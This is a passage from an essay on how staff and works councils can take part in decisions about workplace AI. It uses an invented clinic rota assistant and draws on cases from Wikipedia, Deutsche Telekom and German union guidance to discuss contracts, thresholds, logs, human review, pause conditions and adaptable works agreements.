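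Staff also need enough information to disagree. A council member should be able to find out that *p* is €100 and see the rota that €150 would have produced. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that people without AI expertise cannot discuss design choices until someone explains their effects. Representatives' approval means little if they know only what was in the vendor's presentation, so a useful test is whether they can name a drawback that management did not point out.

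The observer should then find out what happens if staff say no. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which applies lessons from city planning, treats participation as a matter of who has power rather than how many people attend. It recommends rights to audit a system and "pause triggers", conditions under which the system must stop. The clinic could agree to return to the manager's spreadsheet whenever the assistant schedules an early shift straight after a late one more than five times in a week. The written rule is better evidence of staff power than the number of times anyone has used it, because a pause, like a veto, can influence decisions as a threat even when nobody uses it.

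Finally, the clinic should keep a record of what changed. According to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), frameworks for governing AI rarely include concrete ways to link people's input to changes in a system. Mushkani proposes recording, at a minimum, which groups took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced, and how their input became a decision. The clinic should also record which requests it refused and why, because a list of accepted suggestions could make managers look responsive even if they had refused most requests.

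The record also has to include results. Suppose the nurses ask for a penalty of €150 for each late-early and the manager raises it from €100 to €130. This seemingly fair compromise doesn't change the rota in a week when the choice is between three late-earlies and an agency nurse. The late-earlies now score 390 and the agency nurse still scores 400, so the software still picks the late-earlies.

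## Which decisions gain most from participation

The nurses won a concession when the clinic's manager raised *p* to €130, but it did not change that week's rota. Staff and their representatives have limited time, so it matters which decisions they spend it on.

Asking the people affected by a decision can improve the system when they know something the decision-makers don't. If interests conflict, asking may achieve little unless staff can also refuse. Participation has to come early if the organisation can't change the setting later.

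The cases support much of the expectation that participation is worth most in decisions about a system's purpose, the division of tasks, performance data, human review and withdrawal, and least in decisions about the choice of model and security settings, which look purely technical. But they also suggest that the vendor contract, access to data, and thresholds deserve far more attention from staff than this expectation implies.

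The answers in the table are judgements drawn from the cases, since none of the studies compares the decisions directly.

| Decision | Do those affected know something useful? | Do interests conflict? | Can the organisation change it later? | Best evidence | Fitting form of participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes | Often | With difficulty | Repairers in Örebro halted a system that timed their work | Consultation before purchase, with a right to halt |
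| Vendor contract | Yes, about what they need | Often | Rarely before it ends | New York drivers' dispatch program did not record their hours | Consultation before signing |
| Type of model | Little | Rarely | Depends on the vendor | Wikipedia editors reported a bias, and engineers looked for the remedy | Information and a way to report errors |
| Data | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | Italian editors corrected a word list | Consultation, with a veto over sensitive data |
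| Objective | Yes | Yes | If the vendor allows it | Pittsburgh's participants weighed need against distance, in a simulation | Co-design, then a binding agreement |
| Thresholds | Yes | Yes | Easily | Spanish Wikipedia replaced a bot that undid too many good edits | Joint decisions based on real examples |
| Instructions | Yes | Sometimes | At any time | Little direct evidence | Co-design and regular review |
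| Permissions | Yes, about likely harm | Yes | Easily | Deutsche Telekom reserves major personnel decisions for people | Co-determination |
| Human review | Yes | Yes, over time and blame | Yes | American bankers explained loan refusals they could not change | Co-design, with agreed time and powers |
| Use of logs | Little that managers don't know | Strongly | Yes, but not what managers have already seen | Deutsche Telekom pools its agents' scores | Co-determination or an enforceable contract |
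| Withdrawal | Yes, they often see failures first | Often | Only if another method still works | Wikipedia editors got a test of AI summaries paused | Agreed conditions for a pause |
| Encryption and backups | Little | Rarely | Yes | None in these cases | Information |

### The vendor's contract

Few nurses can judge which AI model builds the best rotas, so the expectation is probably right about the model. The contract matters more to them because it determines which other settings can be changed later. New York's drivers, for example, depended on a dispatch program that did not record their hours. A nurse doesn't need to understand neural networks to ask for a contract that lets the clinic change *p*, delete response times and get advance notice of updates.

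Schröter (2023), in *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus*, argues that workplaces should use only software they can shape and should reject closed systems. He leads a volunteer network on technology design at the German trade union confederation's Baden-Württemberg branch. Taken literally, his rule might exclude most commercial language models, because customers cannot change how the vendor trained them. The rule is more practical if it applies to the settings around the model.

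### What the AI is for, and which tasks it takes over

Somers, in *The secret to successful AI implementations?*, reports that MIT researchers have proposed four stages at which employers should seek workers' input: defining the problem, designing the technology and the work around it, training the workforce, and ensuring a fair transition for workers whose jobs change or disappear. For the first stage, Ben Armstrong, one of the researchers, recommends a channel for any employee to suggest a use for AI, rather than a task force of executives. At the design stage, employees who know a process well can meet vendors and explain what they need.

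The proposal draws on more than 50 interviews with academics, managers, AI experts and labour leaders. Julie Shah, another of the researchers, says that in her earlier work automation succeeded best where engineers worked alongside people on the shop floor. This is informed opinion rather than a comparison between firms that did and didn't ask their workers. The four stages also give little guidance on changing a system after its launch or switching it off.

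Interviews by Partnership on AI show that an employer who asks workers only about a tool can miss their ideas for organising the work. A company in sub-Saharan Africa asked workers who labelled images for training AI to help improve their labelling software. They took pride in the work, and the company adopted some of their suggestions. One worker also thought of setting aside the images on which the software failed and correcting them all together, so that the failures would not interrupt the workers' flow. The worker never told the managers or developers, believing that the job was to improve the tool, not to suggest changes like this.

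When the interviewers asked call centre agents in India where they would welcome AI, several wanted a warning before they spoke to an angry customer, or help with calming one down. They thought customers would benefit too. Neither the agents nor the image labeller asked for anything that would clearly harm the employer, so a manager might have found out what they wanted just by asking an open question.

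Deciding which tasks to hand over is harder, because a worker may enjoy a task that looks tedious to a manager. Most of the image labellers preferred working with the software, which was faster and less tiring. But some had regarded drawing careful outlines as a craft, and now spent more of their time correcting the software's mistakes.

Research on workers' preferences can help here. Shao and colleagues (2025), cited in Lee and colleagues' study of 16 American workers, developed a five-level scale of how much human involvement workers want, from full automation to essential human control. They applied it to 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Asking about each task separately makes sense because one person may want different levels of human involvement in different parts of a job. The clinic's manager might be glad to give up phoning round for volunteers but want to keep talking to a nurse whose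 child is ill.

Lee and colleagues point out that such studies mainly show what workers want AI to do, not what happens after an employer introduces it. Workers' preferences also have little influence if the employer gains from ignoring them, as the repairers in Örebro found.

### Settings that need knowledge, and settings that need power

Errors in data often need only a good reporting channel, as with the Italian word list on Wikipedia. A reporting channel can't settle whether to use sickness records, because a nurse with a chronic illness and a manager who wants reliable cover may disagree even when both understand what effect the records would have.

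Thresholds involve both knowledge and conflict, but people can discuss them without technical training, as Spanish Wikipedia's editors did. Thresholds are also easy to change, so an early mistake is less serious, and staff can learn from a trial what they could not have predicted in a meeting. If the clinic sets the minimum number of nurses on a shift too low, it can raise it for the next rota.

Staff can add little factual knowledge to a decision about logs, so they need the power to refuse, which Deutsche Telekom's works council had. Logs also need attention before launch because a manager who has read a list of slow-replying nurses cannot forget it, even if the clinic deletes the list the next day.

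Some decisions about security settings also benefit from participation. Nurses have little reason to argue about encryption, but an IT department may also treat who can open a file as a security matter, and that determines whether staff can rely on a promise about logs. At the mining company Boliden, the union representative's password is a security setting that gives the union real control over when the company can identify workers.

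Workers may need records to challenge the system, however, so deleting every log would be a mistake. A fast-food worker told Lee and colleagues that one coworker was "always, always at the bar" and wondered whether the scheduling software favoured faster people. He could not tell from one day's assignments. Similarly, each of the clinic's rotas might look reasonable even if one nurse worked ten weekends out of twelve and another worked three. An appeal against a single shift would not reveal this, so the works council would need totals for several months, perhaps with numbers in place of names, and the rules that produced them.

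### Responsibility without authority

Human review is often the part of a system that managers use to reassure people. Lee and colleagues' interviews suggest that its value depends on who makes the decision and who has to answer for it. They distinguish three roles for workplace AI:

- An assistant advises a worker who decides and answers for the decision.
- An arbiter decides, and leaves a worker to explain the result.
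- A manager directs work, or makes recommendations that the workplace expects people to follow.

The doctors in the study mostly used AI assistants and could ignore bad advice, so the main task for participation was to make the advice more useful. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when it might perform poorly, for instance because a scan differed from the images it had learned from. He also noted that experts and beginners got the same information, although they needed different things.

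A bank loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. The lending system approved one and refused the other, and he could offer little more than an apology. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had missed these circumstances, but it gave them few ways to add the information or change the recommendation. Participation could have helped both customers and staff by adding a way to record exceptions and giving someone the authority to act on them.

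Formal authority to overrule an AI system may not be enough if using that authority takes extra work. One recruiting director could reject his system's recommendations, but he had to explain himself to his team whenever he did, while following them needed little explanation. In such a workplace, few overrides could mean either that the system is good or that disagreeing with it is too much trouble.

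An agreement that merely requires "human review" would do little to help the clinic's manager if she had only five seconds to check each person's shifts. Grasy, in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide for works councils published by IG Metall, proposes a clause that requires employees to check AI output carefully before using it or passing it on. They can report repeated errors to a designated office, which must investigate. The clause is sensible, but the duty is fair only if staff also get enough time to check.

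Letting every worker override the system would create another problem. A supply chain analyst complained to Lee and colleagues that when people ignored the system's output, it "breaks everything for everyone else". If one nurse refuses a Sunday shift, someone else has to work it. The clinic therefore needs a person who can hear both nurses and change the rota, not just a button that lets them reject shifts.

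Lee and colleagues recommend that, before deployment, organisations ask where in the decision process the AI will be used, who will answer for its output, and what those people will need. Their evidence for the three roles is limited. Each role came mainly from one line of work, so some of the apparent differences between arbiters and assistants may be differences between banking and medicine.

### Keeping the ability to switch it off

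Staff who use a system every day often notice its failures first, but automation can weaken the knowledge that makes their judgement useful. Partnership on AI describes American warehouse workers whose tasks narrowed as AI and robots took over more of the work. They saw less of what happened elsewhere in the building, so they were less able to suggest improvements to the whole process. The fast-food worker who asked about the bar also missed the contact he used to have with managers and colleagues.

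The same could happen at the clinic. After three years with the assistant, the nurses might know that their shifts were bad without knowing what a better rota would look like. The manager could keep the spreadsheet usable by building one rota by hand every three months and comparing it with the assistant's draft. This would take her four Thursdays a year, but it would also let the works council check regularly whether the assistant was still better.

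### General-purpose models and agents

So far the rota assistant has been a product built for one job. Suppose the clinic instead builds it on a general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT. The vendor decides what data to train the model on, how it behaves by default and when to replace it. The clinic still controls the instructions, permissions, access to its own data and much of the record-keeping. Nurses know and care about these settings most, so participation loses less of its value than one might expect when an outside company supplies the model.

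Works councils have reason to focus on how AI is used rather than on inspecting the model. Ranft and Wannöffel note that even developers often cannot fully trace how a large neural network reaches its results, and they favour involving councils and workplace experts throughout the process. Grasy, Seibold and Klengel, in *KI und algorithmische Systeme verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen*, similarly argue that with ChatGPT and Copilot, councils need to go beyond their established procedures for IT systems and look at particular uses.

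These local settings are risky because they are so easy to change. The manager could type, "Offer vacant shifts first to people who reply quickly," and make response times a criterion for extra pay without a programmer or a new purchase. The risk grows if the assistant works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself in other programs. An agent that can read sickness records and book shifts could pass over people who are often ill without anyone at the clinic seeing a list of their names.

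Suppose that in one year the vendor replaces the model four times, the manager rewrites the instructions 24 times, and the clinic connects the assistant to six new programs or data sources. That is 34 changes, about one every eleven days. Only four would come from the vendor, so an agreement written before launch would soon be out of date even if the model stayed the same.

Workers have fewer ways to influence the vendor. One is the partnership that Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, formed in December 2023. According to Somers, its goals include informing labour leaders and workers about AI developments and passing workers' views and expertise on to Microsoft's developers. This dialogue could help with problems that many workplaces share, but it doesn't give workers a right to refuse a new model.

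### Agreements that can keep up

One remedy is an agreement that covers categories of use instead of named products. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) recommends this to employers because they replace tools so often. The clinic might have one category for drafting rotas that a person approves, another for changing shifts without approval, and a third for rating staff. A new vendor's drafting tool could then start under the existing rules. If the manager wanted the assistant to publish rotas by itself, it would move into another category, and she would have to negotiate again.

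Categories save time but can be hard to apply, because a general assistant might draft a rota, approve a shift swap and summarise a nurse's performance in the same morning. The choice of categories also affects who gains. Grasy suggests, as one option, applying co-determination to uses based on the AI Act's high-risk list, but acknowledges that this would leave out many other systems. IG Metall's agreement with its own staff, which permits only Copilot, gives the works council more control over new tools but may need renegotiating sooner.

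Another remedy is to approve minor changes automatically. Under Grasy's proposed wording, a change to an existing system counts as approved if it does not alter the type or extent of the processing of employees' personal data. In the invented year above, this might cut the changes needing approval from 34 to the six new connections, plus any instructions that used personal data in a new way.

The rule suits older concerns about monitoring better than concerns about AI agents. The manager could lower *p* from €150 to €100, or let the assistant publish rotas without her approval, and the assistant would arguably process the same data as before. The clinic's agreement should therefore also require talks when a change affects the objective, permissions or human review. Both sides would have to accept that some useful changes would take longer.

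Grasy also recommends "living" agreements, with a duty to review them and regular meetings between the two sides. A two-hour meeting every three months, with two people from each side, would take 32 working hours a year. A large company can manage that, but Ranft and Wannöffel warn that works councils in small and medium-sized firms often lack the time to study AI because few or none of their members are released from their normal jobs. The clinic could hardly copy Deutsche Telekom's procedures, which depend on permanent joint committees and continuous discussion.

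A review date may also pass without a review. The clinic could make a review more likely by letting each new permission expire after six months unless both sides renew it, which would give the manager a reason to call the meeting. But a useful function might then stop working because two busy people hadn't found time to meet.

Schröter proposes a more ambitious method, the moderated specification dialogue. German works councils have often let an employer try out new software in one department, evaluated the results and then negotiated an agreement. He wants negotiations on complex AI systems to begin before the employer buys or tests anything, because developers have told him that some systems are extremely expensive or impossible to correct once they are running.

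In the dialogue, employees or their representatives meet the IT specialists, and an independent outsider moderates. Managers and experts on subjects such as health or data protection may join them. The employees describe as precisely as they can how the work is done and what they need, and the IT specialists translate this into technical requirements. Schröter's network offers a list of 40 criteria as a starting point. The results go into the software as well as the works agreement.

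At the clinic, the nurses might ask that nobody work more than two late-earlies a month. The IT specialist could turn this into a rule that rejects any draft that gives someone a third in a month. Unlike the penalty *p*, the rule would hold however much an agency nurse cost. If the assistant used a language model, a written instruction might not be reliable enough, so a separate program should check each draft.

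Schröter's argument for starting early is strongest for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as the vendor contract. He is particularly worried about software that continually changes itself through use. Most of today's language models do not retrain themselves during use, although new instructions, new data or a vendor update can change their behaviour. The clinic can often reverse its own changes.

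The city of Stuttgart has made the method legally binding. Its staff council, the public-sector counterpart of a works council, won an agreement that includes the dialogue and, according to Schröter, amounts to a veto. The agreement received two awards in 2022, but the city planned its first dialogues for early 2023 and still had details to work out (Kommune21, 2023), so the awards recognised the agreement and not its results. A later publication with the same title, *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* (Schröter, 2026), adds a co-determination plan and a checklist to the method.

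Schröter gives no figures for the time or money a dialogue takes. Three two-hour sessions with four nurses, the manager and an IT specialist would take 36 working hours, plus the moderator's fee and any changes to the software. That may be worthwhile before the clinic signs a three-year contract, but repeating it for each of 24 new instructions would be excessive.

Some effects will also become clear only when people use the system. Grasy therefore recommends pilots, with the works council's prior approval and an agreed time limit and number of users. The nurses could use a three-month pilot to find out which value of *p* gives them acceptable rotas. When the pilot ended, the clinic would normally have to delete the personal data it had collected, so if it decided against the assistant, it would not keep a record of who had been slow to answer.
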